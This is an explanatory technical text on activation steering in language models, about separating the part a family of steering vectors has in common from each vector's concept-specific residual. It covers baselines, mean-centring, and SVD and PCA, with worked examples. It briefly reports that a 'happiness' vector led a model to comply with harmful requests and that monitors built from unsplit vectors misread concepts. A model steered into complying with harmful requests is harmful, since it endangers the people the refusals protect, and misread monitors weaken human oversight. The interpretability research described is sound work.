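# Separating the common and concept-specific parts of steering vectors

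## Steering vectors, families of related concepts, and the two-part split

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. It adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state while the model generates text. This can make the output angrier, warmer, or more likely to be a refusal. Researchers usually build one vector per concept, but vectors for related concepts often overlap. When they do, a vector's label is a poor guide to its effect. One way to handle the overlap is to split each vector into a part shared by the whole group of related vectors and a remainder specific to one concept.

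### Activations and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector. It then transforms these vectors through a series of layers, often several dozen. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights, learned in training, stay fixed.

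At each token, the layers pass their results along through a single running vector, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) defines it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes this sum as its input and adds its own output to it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can store different information in different directions. Steering is simple because an experimenter can add a vector to the sum just as a layer does. Later layers then receive that vector as part of their input, and it persists unless one of them cancels it.

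Write h for the residual stream at some token and layer. Steering replaces it:

h → h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the concept, and a negative α pushes it away. Experimenters often add the vector at one layer near the middle of the model, for every token the model generates. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, found that large values of α degraded the text. Activations have larger norms in some layers and models than in others, so several groups state α relative to the typical norm of h. A strength of 0.5 then means adding a vector with half the norm of an average activation.

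### Building a vector from examples

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a steering vector from two prompts. They ran "Love" and "Hate" through a model, recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. A vector from a single pair can be unreliable, because the two prompts may differ in ways unrelated to love. Panickssery and colleagues therefore averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one gave an answer showing the behaviour and the other gave an answer showing its opposite, so the subtraction removed much of what the question itself contributed to the activations.

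The result is the difference in means. With h₊ for activations on positive examples and h₋ for activations on negative ones,

v = mean(h₊) − mean(h₋)

The recipe also works without pairs, for instance with a set of angry stories against a set of neutral ones. For paired data, Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that no other fixed vector does better at moving negative activations onto their positive partners, if squared distance is the measure of error. The reason is short. Let d = h₊ − h₋ for one pair, and let d̄ be the average of d over all pairs. The average error of any candidate v then breaks into two terms:

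mean |d − v|² = mean |d − d̄|² + |d̄ − v|²

The term mean |d − d̄|² does not depend on v. The term |d̄ − v|² is zero exactly when v equals d̄, the difference in means.

This result concerns distances between activations and does not show what the average difference consists of. If the angry stories also contain more dialogue than the neutral ones, the vector will partly represent dialogue. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) therefore treat a difference-in-means vector as a composite of several concepts.

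### Cosine and projection

Two pieces of arithmetic describe how far vectors overlap. Imagine a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, where the first records how emotional a text is and the second how pleasant. Suppose the steering vectors, built against neutral text, are

happy = (12, 5)
angry = (12, −5)

Each vector has length √(144 + 25) = 13. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Here the dot product is 12 × 12 − 5 × 5 = 119, so the cosine is 119/169, or about 0.70.

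Projection measures how far a vector extends in a given direction, and is calculated as the dot product of the vector with a vector of length 1 in that direction. Projecting "angry" onto the direction of "happy" gives 119/13, or about 9.2. Adding the "angry" vector therefore moves an activation about 9.2 units along the happy direction, compared with 13 for the "happy" vector.

A cosine of 0.70 is large for a high-dimensional space. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Cosines between steering vectors tend to be further from zero, even when the concepts are unrelated. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the vectors for 500 assorted concepts had an average pairwise cosine of 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281.

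### The split

A family is a set of steering vectors for related concepts, built in the same way on the same model and layer. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) uses a family of vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao et al., 2026) uses a family of ten, one for each pole of the Big Five personality dimensions (such as outgoing and solitary, or nervous and calm).

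Number the members of a family 1, 2, 3 and so on, and write member i as

v_i = c + r_i

The vector c is the common part, which is the same for every member of the family, and the residual r_i is what remains of member i after subtracting c. (This residual is unrelated to the residual stream.) The equation doesn't determine c, because any c satisfies it if r_i = v_i − c. The split therefore needs a rule for choosing c, usually the mean of the family. In the toy model, the mean is c = (12, 0), and the residuals are (0, 5) for "happy" and (0, −5) for "angry". The common part accounts for 144/169, or about 85 per cent, of each vector's squared length.

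With the split, the steering formula becomes h + αc + αr_i, so every vector in the family adds the same term αc. If the vectors for "angry" and "happy" largely coincide, the common part may produce nearly all of the effect, in which case the two labels name roughly the same intervention. Or the residual, though short, may determine which emotion the output expresses, while c only strengthens the effect. We can't tell which is true from lengths and angles alone, because the later layers are nonlinear and may respond strongly to a short component.

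In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) built emotion vectors for Moshi, an open speech model that listens and talks at the same time. The "angry" and "happy" vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.69, and adding the "angry" vector produced speech that an emotion classifier scored higher for happiness than for anger.

### Common part and shared axis

Writers on steering use "shared" in two senses. It can refer to a common part, which every member of the family contains, or to a shared axis, which is a direction along which the members differ in degree or in sign.

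Emotions illustrate the toy model's distinction between the common part and the shared axis. Happy, angry, sad and frightened texts are all emotional, so if the vectors come from a comparison with neutral text, each vector can have an "emotional rather than neutral" component with the same sign. This is the common part, and it belongs to c. The shared axis is "pleasant rather than unpleasant", which also concerns the whole family, but happiness lies towards one end and anger towards the other. Averaging over a balanced set of emotions cancels it, so it ends up in the residuals.

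Removing the common part thus leaves the shared axis in place. Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the mean over all their emotions when they built the vectors, and the residuals still lined up mainly by pleasantness, from fear and panic at one end to joy and optimism at the other. The emotion averages in *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) also vary most along pleasantness. A residual is specific to its concept only in the sense that c has been removed from it. It can still be closely related to the other residuals, and in the toy case the two residuals are exact opposites.

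The two notions can also nearly coincide. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded average activations while models played characters such as a ghost or a consultant, and while they answered as the ordinary assistant. If the assistant is the baseline, the common part of the role family is the average role minus the assistant, which Lu and colleagues computed with the sign reversed. They also used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the roles vary most. At the middle layer of each of three models, the two directions had a cosine above 0.71. We would expect such a match if every role contains the same departure from the assistant, but some contain much more of it than others. Emotions could behave the same way, since rage is more emotional than annoyance.

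### Why separate the parts

One practical reason to split steering vectors is to reduce off-target effects, which are unintended changes in other behaviours. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and scored the output on 67 behaviours. They found significant side effects in 33 to 50 per cent of the pairs they tested. If the spillover comes from a common part, steering with the residual alone should reduce it.

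That condition may well not hold. In the same data, neither the cosine between two steering vectors nor any variant of it explained more than 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. This is partly because side effects can be asymmetric. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A cosine can't represent this difference because it is the same whichever vector comes first. Behaviours may also overlap when vectors do not. The five trait vectors in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) were nearly orthogonal, with a largest cosine of 0.086, yet they pushed the model towards the same kind of behaviour. A residual with clean geometry is therefore worth testing by steering, because the geometry alone doesn't establish how the residual will affect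 behaviour.

Overlap also gets in the way of combining traits. Adding two members of a family gives

v₁ + v₂ = 2c + r₁ + r₂

so the common part goes in twice, and with ten members it would go in ten times. In the toy model, happy plus angry is (24, 0): twice the emotionality and no pleasantness in either direction. Subtracting one member from another has the opposite effect, since c disappears and only r₁ − r₂ remains. This matters to anyone who wants, for example, a model that is warm but does not flatter. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found that the vectors for warmth and sycophancy point in similar directions, and that steering against sycophancy cut a model's warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5.

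Once the parts are separated, an experimenter can add c once, at a chosen strength, and then add the residuals they want. Some conflicts would remain. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic", whose sum can overshoot. It reports −0.45 between "concise" and "expert", which partly cancel, and removing a common part would not obviously fix that. Overlap is also not the only obstacle to combining vectors. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that each trait was expressed less as more vectors were combined, under every method of combining them.

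The remaining motive is to know what a vector represents. Hiramatsu and colleagues cite a "happiness" vector that led a model to comply with harmful requests, an effect its label does not suggest. The same uncertainty affects monitoring, where researchers project a model's activations onto a vector to measure how strongly a concept is present. Suppose a text in the toy model is emotional but neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so that its activation differs from neutral by (12, 0). Its projection onto the "angry" direction is 144/13, or about 11.1, compared with 13 for a fully angry text. A monitor built from the unsplit vector would therefore give the text 85 per cent of the full anger score, even though the text is not angry.

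### The order of work

The first step is to choose a baseline, which determines whether the vectors have a common part to find. Against neutral text, the toy family has c = (12, 0), but "happy minus angry" is (0, 10) because the subtraction cancels the emotionality. The next step is to compute c, the mean of the vectors, and the residuals. Any set of vectors has a mean, so c must then be checked to confirm that it reflects the concepts and is not a product of the prompts or the arithmetic. If it passes, it can be tested in a steering experiment alongside the residuals, with all the vectors rescaled to the same length so that the experiment compares their directions and not their strengths. The findings for emotions, personas, and refusal and misalignment come next, along with when the split is worth making.

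## Choosing what to subtract when the vectors are built

A steering vector is the difference between two average activations, so it depends on the comparison text as much as on the concept. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with film reviews. "This film is wonderful" can be compared with "This film is awful", which expresses the opposite opinion, or with "This film lasts two hours", which expresses none. Someone could label either resulting vector "positive sentiment", but subtracting the negative sentence removes what opinions have in common, while subtracting the neutral one keeps it.

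### One baseline for the whole family

Write μ_i for the average activation on texts that show concept i, μ_0 for the average on neutral texts, and μ̄ for the average of the μ_i over the family. With neutral text as the baseline, the steering vector is v_i = μ_i − μ_0. Adding and subtracting μ̄ gives

μ_i − μ_0 = (μ̄ − μ_0) + (μ_i − μ̄)

The term c = μ̄ − μ_0 is the same for every member, and the terms r_i = μ_i − μ̄ average to zero over the family, so this is the split v_i = c + r_i.

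The neutral average appears in c but not in r_i, so swapping one set of neutral texts for another changes every steering vector and the cosines between them, but does not change the residuals.

In the toy model, suppose the average activations are (13, 5) for happy texts, (13, −5) for angry texts and (1, 0) for neutral ones. Subtracting the neutral average gives the vectors used earlier, (12, 5) and (12, −5), with common part (12, 0). Now suppose the neutral texts are polite customer-service replies, which are slightly pleasant and average (1, 2). The vectors become (12, 3) and (12, −7), and their common part becomes (12, −2). Steering with this common part would now make text a little unpleasant as well as more emotional, even though only the neutral texts changed. The residuals are still (0, 5) and (0, −5).

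The same algebra holds for any baseline b that all members share:

μ_i − b = (μ̄ − b) + (μ_i − μ̄)

If nothing is subtracted, b is zero and the common part c is the whole average activation μ̄, most of which may have nothing to do with the family. If the baseline is general text, c is the difference between the family and general text. If the baseline is the family's own average, c is zero. The choice of a shared baseline changes c but not the residuals, so someone who needs only the residuals can skip the neutral text. Any error in a shared baseline enters every vector and can be mistaken for a common part, which a later section discusses.

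The residuals do depend on which concepts are in the family. For a family of n members,

μ_i − μ̄ = (1 − 1/n) × (μ_i − average of the other members)

A residual compares one concept with the rest of the list. In the toy family of two, the "happy" residual (0, 5) is half of "happy minus angry". In a long list, the residual is close to the full difference between the concept and the average of the others, which depends on what else is in the list. Of the 171 emotion words that Sofroniew and colleagues used, 98 fall into clusters labelled fear and overwhelm, hostile anger, or despair and shame, and only 44 fall into the clusters for joy, contentment and gratitude. The average of this list is therefore probably unpleasant, although the fear cluster also includes words such as "amazed". A residual from this list shows how an emotion differs from that average, not from an absence of emotion.

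### A different baseline for each member

With an opposite-concept baseline, each member has its own comparison text. Let ν_i be the average activation for the opposite of concept i, and ν̄ the average of the ν_i. Then

μ_i − ν_i = (μ̄ − ν̄) + [(μ_i − μ̄) − (ν_i − ν̄)]

Anything that a concept and its opposite both contain cancels, from the wording of the questions to the emotionality of "happy" and "angry".

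The common part that remains is the difference between the average target and the average opposite. If every target is a bad trait, such as cruelty, flattery or dishonesty, and every opposite is the corresponding virtue, the common part can represent "undesirable rather than desirable", even though each comparison on its own looks specific to one trait. The residuals now depend on the opposites too, so a poorly chosen opposite for flattery will distort the flattery residual.

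Some families contain both poles of every dimension, such as outgoing and solitary. If each vector is its own pole minus the opposite one, every vector has an exact negative in the family. The mean is then zero, so an experimenter would find no common part, whatever the model represents.

Opposite concepts can share much of what this subtraction discards. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared the main directions in activations on positive sentences with those on negative sentences. The overlap was roughly 0.50 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 means the two sets of directions are at right angles and 1 means they span the same space. The paper did not subtract a mean from the activations, so some of this overlap will come from features that any English sentence would produce, rather than from sentiment.

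Many concepts, such as science fiction, also lack a clear opposite, so it is hard to choose what text to subtract. This difficulty led to a more general method.

### General text and mean-centring

Language-model activations share an offset from zero, so even unrelated texts tend to have activations that point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. Averaging the activations on target texts without subtracting anything therefore gives a vector that consists partly of this offset.

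Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, proposed subtracting the average activation on a sample of the model's training text. They modelled an activation as

x = αf + b + noise

Here f is the direction for the target behaviour, α is how strongly the text shows that behaviour (not the steering strength), and b is the offset present in every activation. The noise term is everything else about the individual text. Averaging over many target texts should shrink the noise towards zero and leave αf + b. Averaging over general text should leave roughly b, so the difference between the two averages is αf.

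They tested this on short stories written by GPT-3.5, 200 in each of three genres. To interpret a vector, they ranked the words in GPT-2 XL's vocabulary by how strongly the vector would favour each one if passed directly to the model's output. At layer 29, the uncentred vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports had the same top five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After centring, the fantasy list began with "enchanted" and "mystical", the science-fiction list included "interstellar", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

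Without a baseline, the common part was μ̄, and it dominated all three vectors. Centring reduced it to the difference between the stories and general text, which isn't zero. At layer 1, the centred lists for fantasy and science fiction still shared "Celestial" and "Primordial", and both vectors' most suppressed words included "News", "Reply" and "National". The general text came from web pages, so the vectors probably still contained a component that distinguishes stories from web pages. The noise term can't average to zero if all the target texts share a feature besides the target behaviour.

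Centring also improved steering. Jorgensen and colleagues found that a vector made from affectionate text reduced toxicity and raised positive sentiment in GPT-2 Small more when it was centred. In GPT-J, they tested function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. Centring raised average accuracy over six tasks at layer 15 from 29.2 to 45.7 per cent. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English into French.

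Centring did not help at every layer, and the size of the offset did not seem to predict where centring would help. The Llama 2 models also had much smaller offsets than GPT-J. Removing the offset is sensible, but the simple model above doesn't explain when it matters.

Jorgensen and colleagues suggested that methods based on opposites may centre the vectors implicitly. The algebra supports this, because b is present in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Subtracting a neutral baseline has the same effect. Mean-centring is therefore most useful when there is no natural comparison text.

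A related shortcut subtracts the average of the whole dataset, target examples included. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes this as a common choice when matched counterexamples are unavailable. If a fraction p of the dataset shows the behaviour, with average μ₊, and the rest has average μ₋, then

μ₊ − [pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋] = (1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

The direction is the same as for target minus non-target; only the length changes. But if nearly all the examples show the behaviour, the difference shrinks towards zero and sampling error can be larger than the difference itself.

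The extreme case is subtracting a class's own average from its examples. In *The Geometry of Conceptors*, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested this by summarising positive sentences with 20 directions and measuring how much of the positive-minus-negative difference in unseen data those directions captured. In Gemma 2 2B, the directions captured 52 per cent of the difference when the researchers subtracted the positive sentences' own mean, and 78 per cent when they subtracted the mean of positive and negative sentences together.

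### The recipe for the Claude emotion vectors

Several 2026 studies copy the procedure that Sofroniew and colleagues used for Claude. They had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 1,200 stories per emotion. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through behaviour, dialogue and bodily sensations. The construction then had three steps:

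1. Average the residual-stream activations in each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. Average these over the stories for each emotion, and subtract the mean across emotions.
3. Record activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, find the principal components that explain half of their variance, and project those components out of every emotion vector.

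All the emotions share the same topics, so the subtraction in step 2 cancels much of what the topics contribute. It also removes the common part, so the resulting vectors are already residuals. Studying the common part of this family requires going back to the averages μ_i and choosing another baseline.

Step 3 works differently. Principal components are directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the data vary along them. If u_1 to u_K are the chosen components, each of length 1, then projecting them out gives

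r_i′ = r_i − (r_i · u_1)u_1 − … − (r_i · u_K)u_K

The new vector has no component along any of those directions. In the neutral transcripts, a person asks an AI for help with tasks such as code, factual questions and summaries, so their main components should represent things like subject matter and format. In the earlier example of angry stories with extra dialogue, the projection may remove the dialogue component from the vector. Sofroniew and colleagues added the step because features unrelated to emotion sometimes affected their measurements. It reduced fluctuations from one token to the next, but their qualitative findings also held without it.

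The projection removes a different amount from each member, so it changes the residuals, unlike subtracting the same baseline vector from all of them. The projection also cannot replace a neutral baseline. Principal component analysis normally centres its data first, so the components describe how neutral texts differ from one another, not how they differ from emotional texts.

### What the projection can remove by mistake

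The projection removes a direction even if the concept depends on it. Suppose the neutral texts in the toy model differ mainly in how pleasant they are. Their top component is then (0, 1), and projecting it out turns both residuals, (0, 5) and (0, −5), into (0, 0), so they no longer distinguish happiness from anger.

Anthropic's prompt for the neutral transcripts reduces this risk by forbidding any expression of feeling, including pleasantries such as "Great question!". But neutral conversations can still differ in formality, certainty or urgency, and the vectors for "calm", "nervous" and "desperate" may well depend on these features.

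*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that the projection removed 18 per cent of the variance in the emotion vectors of a Gemma model without instruction training. This figure doesn't show how much of the removed variance was noise and how much was emotion. The replication used reconstructed neutral texts because Anthropic had published the prompt but not the transcripts.

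Other groups have used different neutral texts. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* (2026) used 1,004 neutral dialogues, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used 40 neutral stories, and *The Geometry of Yes* used 600 neutral stories on the same topics as its emotional ones. All three kept the 50 per cent threshold, but it can remove different directions depending on the texts, because the directions that explain half the variance of 40 stories may not match those that explain half the variance of 1,004 dialogues.

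*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* and *The Geometry of Yes* apply the projection directly after averaging, without subtracting the family mean. Their vectors therefore keep the common part, except for whatever lies in the removed directions. We should expect higher cosines between these vectors than between the Claude vectors, even if the two models represent emotions in the same way.

One can also estimate the unwanted variation from the emotional data, which avoids assuming that neutral conversations vary in the same ways as emotional text. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) starts from pairs of responses to the same scenario, one emotional and one neutral, and subtracts the neutral activation from the emotional one. It averages these differences for each emotion, treats the deviations from the average as noise from individual scenarios, and then removes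 a subspace.

Experimenters should keep the raw vectors for comparison, whichever method they choose. The Gemma replication did so and reported where the choice affected its results. The design of *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) goes further by steering with both raw and cleaned directions, scaled to the same length.

### Subtracting the same component twice

Combining these steps carelessly can damage the model's output. In one experiment on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, the experimenter subtracted the mean of the whole dataset from the activations for twelve emotions, then removed a direction computed from a neutral sentence. In early runs, the model produced garbled text and drifted into other languages. The experimenter concluded that both steps had removed the same shared component, and switched off the second step.

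Subtracting the offset twice would be harmful. If every activation contains the offset b, subtracting b once leaves r_i, and subtracting it again leaves r_i − b. Adding r_i − b during steering counteracts the offset that every normal activation contains, so later layers receive an input unlike any they received in training.

The experimenter described the neutral step as a projection, but it probably acted as a subtraction, because a projection leaves nothing in that direction to remove a second time. This error is easy to check for, since centred vectors average to zero and still do after a correct projection. If the average of the finished vectors is large and points away from the typical activation, the offset was probably subtracted twice.

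### Which tokens to read

The averages also depend on where in the text the experimenter reads the activations. Panickssery and colleagues read them at the last token of each example, which *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists as part of the standard method. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged them over most of each story.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on three open models. The target behaviours included mentioning a given thing, adopting a style, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. The researchers varied the source text and the tokens but kept the steering method fixed. They counted an output as a success if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. The average success rates were as follows.

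| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The best source was the end of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before the model had produced any of it, and the worst was answers that displayed the behaviour. Ye and colleagues concluded that a good steering vector represents what the model is about to do. They think averages over answers work partly because a model in the middle of an angry answer is also about to continue it.

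To test this, they computed a direction from activations just before the target behaviour and projected it out of the answer-based vectors. With prompt and answer together, the stronger source, success fell from 52.1 to 30.5 per cent in Gemma, from 52.7 to 33.4 per cent in Qwen and from 23.1 to 14.9 per cent in Llama. The losses were smaller with answers alone, at 3 to 7 percentage points.

Some loss was likely under any interpretation, because the removed direction came from a source that steers well towards the same target. More than half of the original success also remained in each model. A separate experiment is more persuasive because it used tasks such as giving a word's antonym, where the model has nothing left to continue once the answer has appeared. Vectors from completed answers steered far worse on these tasks than vectors taken just before the answer.

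For a family of vectors, the main lesson is to take the neutral baseline activations from the same kind of position as the concept activations. If the concept activations come from just before an answer and the baseline activations from the middle of a text, the part common to all the vectors will include a representation of being about to answer, which has nothing to do with the concepts.

Ye and colleagues designed a baseline that matches the position exactly. They shortened each prompt to its final question and the opening words of the reply, deleting the instruction and examples that called for the target behaviour. They then subtracted the activation at the end of this shortened prompt, a method they call tail subtraction. For vectors built by simple averaging, this method gave the highest success rate in all three models.

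| Model | No baseline | Ordinary negative examples | Matched shortened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.8% | 60.1% | 86.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8% | 34.8% | 54.6% |

These are the best scores over many layers and strengths, so they are more useful for ranking the baselines than for predicting performance in practice. They are still direct evidence that the choice of baseline affects steering as well as the vectors' geometry.

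Tokens with unusually large norms are best left out. *The Psychology of an AI Hacker* reports that the token marking the beginning of a text and attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of the model's attention regardless of their meaning, had norms 10 to 100 times larger than those of ordinary tokens. In a text of 200 tokens, one token with 100 times the usual norm would account for about a third of the total norm. Subtraction cancels much of this effect if the token behaves the same way in both sets of texts, but starting at a later token, as in the Claude recipe, avoids the problem at the beginning of the text.

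In conversations, it also matters whose turn the tokens belong to. Sofroniew and colleagues found that vectors for the assistant's emotions built from the assistant's turns were nearly at right angles to those built from the user's turns.

### Choosing a baseline

The best baseline for splitting a family of vectors is usually neutral text that matches the concept texts in topic, format and token position. Subtracting it leaves a common part to study and gives the same residuals as subtracting the family average. For a family of roles, the neutral text can be replies from the ordinary assistant. The other baselines suit narrower purposes. In the table, μ_g is the average activation on general text.

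| Baseline | Common part | What it removes | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | μ̄ | Nothing | As a control |
| General text | μ̄ − μ_g | The offset present in all activations | When there is no opposite or matched neutral text, as with story genres |
| Matched neutral text | μ̄ − μ_0 | The offset, plus shared topic and format | To study the common part or steer with it |
| Opposite concept | μ̄ − ν̄, or zero if the family contains both poles | Everything a concept shares with its opposite | To move output between two poles, such as rude and polite |
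| Family average | Zero | Everything the members share equally | When only the residuals matter |
| Any of these, then projecting out neutral-text components | The common part above, without its extent in the removed directions | Also the main directions along which neutral texts vary | When topic or format still affects the vectors; keep the raw versions for comparison |

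## Computing the common part and the residuals

The equation v_i = c + r_i does not determine c, and researchers use several procedures to compute it. Most of these procedures give the same c for a simple family of steering vectors, but they give different results when the vectors contain the shared component in unequal amounts or with opposite signs.

All of them start from a matrix V with one row for each of the n steering vectors and one column for each dimension of the residual stream. Three vectors in three dimensions are enough to follow the arithmetic:

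v₁ = (3, 2, 0)
v₂ = (3, −1, 1)
v₃ = (3, −1, −1)

Their squared lengths are 13, 11 and 11, which add up to 35.

### The family mean

The usual rule sets c to the average of the vectors:

c = (v₁ + … + v_n)/n

In the example c is (3, 0, 0), and the residuals v_i − c are (0, 2, 0), (0, −1, 1) and (0, −1, −1). Because the residuals add up to zero, the squared lengths divide exactly:

Σ|v_i|² = n|c|² + Σ|r_i|²

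In the example this is 35 = 27 + 8, so the common part holds 27/35, or 77 per cent, of the squared length. The common part's share can be at least as large in real families. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of language models' errors on medical questions, reports that 88 per cent of each contrast vector aligned with one shared "incorrect versus correct" direction. Such figures are comparable only if they all refer to length or all refer to squared length, because a component with 88 per cent of a vector's length has only 77 per cent of its squared length.

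*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) uses texts in groups of six, with the same scenario and event told in six emotions. It subtracts each group's mean from the group's six activations, averages the results for each emotion, subtracts the global mean and rescales every vector to length 1. The paper treats the group mean as a neutral baseline, but subtracting it cancels the scenario whether or not the mean is neutral. Rescaling discards how far each emotion lies from the average, so the lengths are worth saving first. The rescaled vectors also no longer add up to zero.

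### The first singular vector of the uncentred stack

The mean assumes that every member contains the same amount of the common part. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, drops that assumption. Applied to V as it stands, it returns the unit vector s that makes

(v₁·s)² + (v₂·s)² + … + (v_n·s)²

as large as possible. This is the first right singular vector. Member i then contains the amount v_i·s of the shared direction, and its remainder is v_i − (v_i·s)s.

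In the example, the squares of the first coordinates sum to 27, those of the second to 6 and those of the third to 2, while the products of different coordinates sum to zero. The first singular vector is therefore the x axis, (1, 0, 0). It accounts for 27/35 of the total squared length, and the remainders are the same as before.

That agreement depends on the common part being large. For any unit vector u,

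Σ(v_i·u)² = n(c·u)² + Σ(r_i·u)²

The first term is largest along the direction of the mean, and the second is largest along the direction in which the members differ most. In the example, the maximum is 27 for the first term and 6 for the second. If the first coordinate of each vector were 1 instead of 3, the maxima would be 3 and 6, and the first singular vector would lie along the y axis, even though all three vectors would still contain (1, 0, 0).

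This happens in real models. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) built "true minus false" vectors from pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". In the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the vectors for affirmative and negated statements had a cosine of −0.415. When Vicidomini stacked differences from both kinds of statement, the first singular vector had a cosine of 0.959 with the contrast between the two truth vectors and only 0.157 with their sum.

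If two vectors have the same length and a cosine of k, their sum and difference are at right angles. The direction of the sum holds (1 + k)/2 of the total squared length, and the direction of the difference holds (1 − k)/2. The first singular vector is the direction with the larger share, so with only two members it is the common part (the sum) when the cosine is positive and the contrast (the difference) when it is negative. At k = −0.415 the shares are 29 and 71 per cent, so the contrast comes first.

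Signs cause a second difficulty. Vicidomini proves that reversing the sign of any row of the matrix leaves its right singular vectors unchanged, apart from their own arbitrary sign. A family in which every member contains +3 units of s can therefore give the same s as a family in which half the members contain +3 and half −3. In the first family s is a common part, and in the second it is a shared axis. The projections v_i·s distinguish the two cases, because they all have the same sign in the first family and mixed signs in the second. In the example they are 3, 3, 3, so s is a common part.

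The sign of s also needs to be chosen before steering with it. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, projects the positive and negative examples onto the computed direction and reverses it if the negative ones score higher. For a family, choosing the sign that gives s a positive dot product with the mean serves the same purpose.

Longer vectors also get more weight, because the sum contains squared projections. Rescaling every row to length 1 beforehand gives each member the same weight. When Vicidomini did this for four models, the new directions had cosines of 0.966 to 0.984 with the old ones, so length mattered little there. It could matter more in a family where one concept's vector is several times longer than the rest.

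### Principal component analysis after centring

Since principal component analysis (PCA) normally centres its input, applying it to a family means subtracting c from every row and then finding the unit vector p that maximises

(r₁·p)² + (r₂·p)² + … + (r_n·p)²

The residuals in the example have a total squared length of 8. The y direction accounts for 6 of this and the z direction for 2, so the first component is (0, 1, 0), with 75 per cent of the total. It separates v₁ from v₂ and v₃. The x axis, which was the first component without centring, now has no variance.

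"First component" can mean the common part or the main contrast between members, depending on whether the vectors were centred first, which papers often don't mention. Library functions named PCA usually centre by default, while functions named SVD usually don't.

The effect of centring is easy to miss in EasySteer, which offers two similar-looking PCA methods for a set of positive and negative pairs. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both members and applies PCA to the results; the other applies PCA to the differences. If d is the difference for one pair, the first method applies PCA to +d/2 and −d/2. These average to zero, so centring changes nothing, and the result is the uncentred singular vector of the differences. In the second method, a PCA routine that centres will subtract the mean difference, which is the usual steering vector. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ were the differences for three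 pairs, the first method would return the x axis and the second the y axis.

The same question arises for *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, which computes each emotion vector as the first eigenvector of the covariance matrix of that emotion's cleaned differences over many tasks. Covariance ordinarily measures variation around the mean, so the first eigenvector for anger would be the direction in which its expression varies most from task to task, which need not be the direction from neutral to angry. Not subtracting the mean would avoid this.

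### When the members contain unequal amounts

If some members contain more of the common part than others, as rage may be more emotional than annoyance, each needs its own amount a_i of a shared unit direction s:

v_i = a_i s + r_i

If v₂ is instead (5, −1, 1) and v₃ is (1, −1, −1), with v₁ as before, the amounts become 3, 5 and 1, but the mean is still (3, 0, 0).

| | Amounts 3, 3, 3 | Amounts 3, 5, 1 |
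|---|---|---|
| Mean | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Share of squared length in the mean | 77.1% | 62.8% |
| First singular vector, uncentred | (1, 0, 0) | (0.99, 0, 0.12) |
| Share of squared length along it | 77.1% | 82.5% |
| First component after centring | (0, 1, 0) | (0.89, 0, 0.45) |
| Share of the centred variance along it | 75.0% | 62.5% |

The first component after centring now lies mostly along the common part rather than the y axis, because the members now differ mainly in how much of the common part they contain. This pattern would explain why the two versions of the Assistant Axis mentioned earlier nearly coincide.

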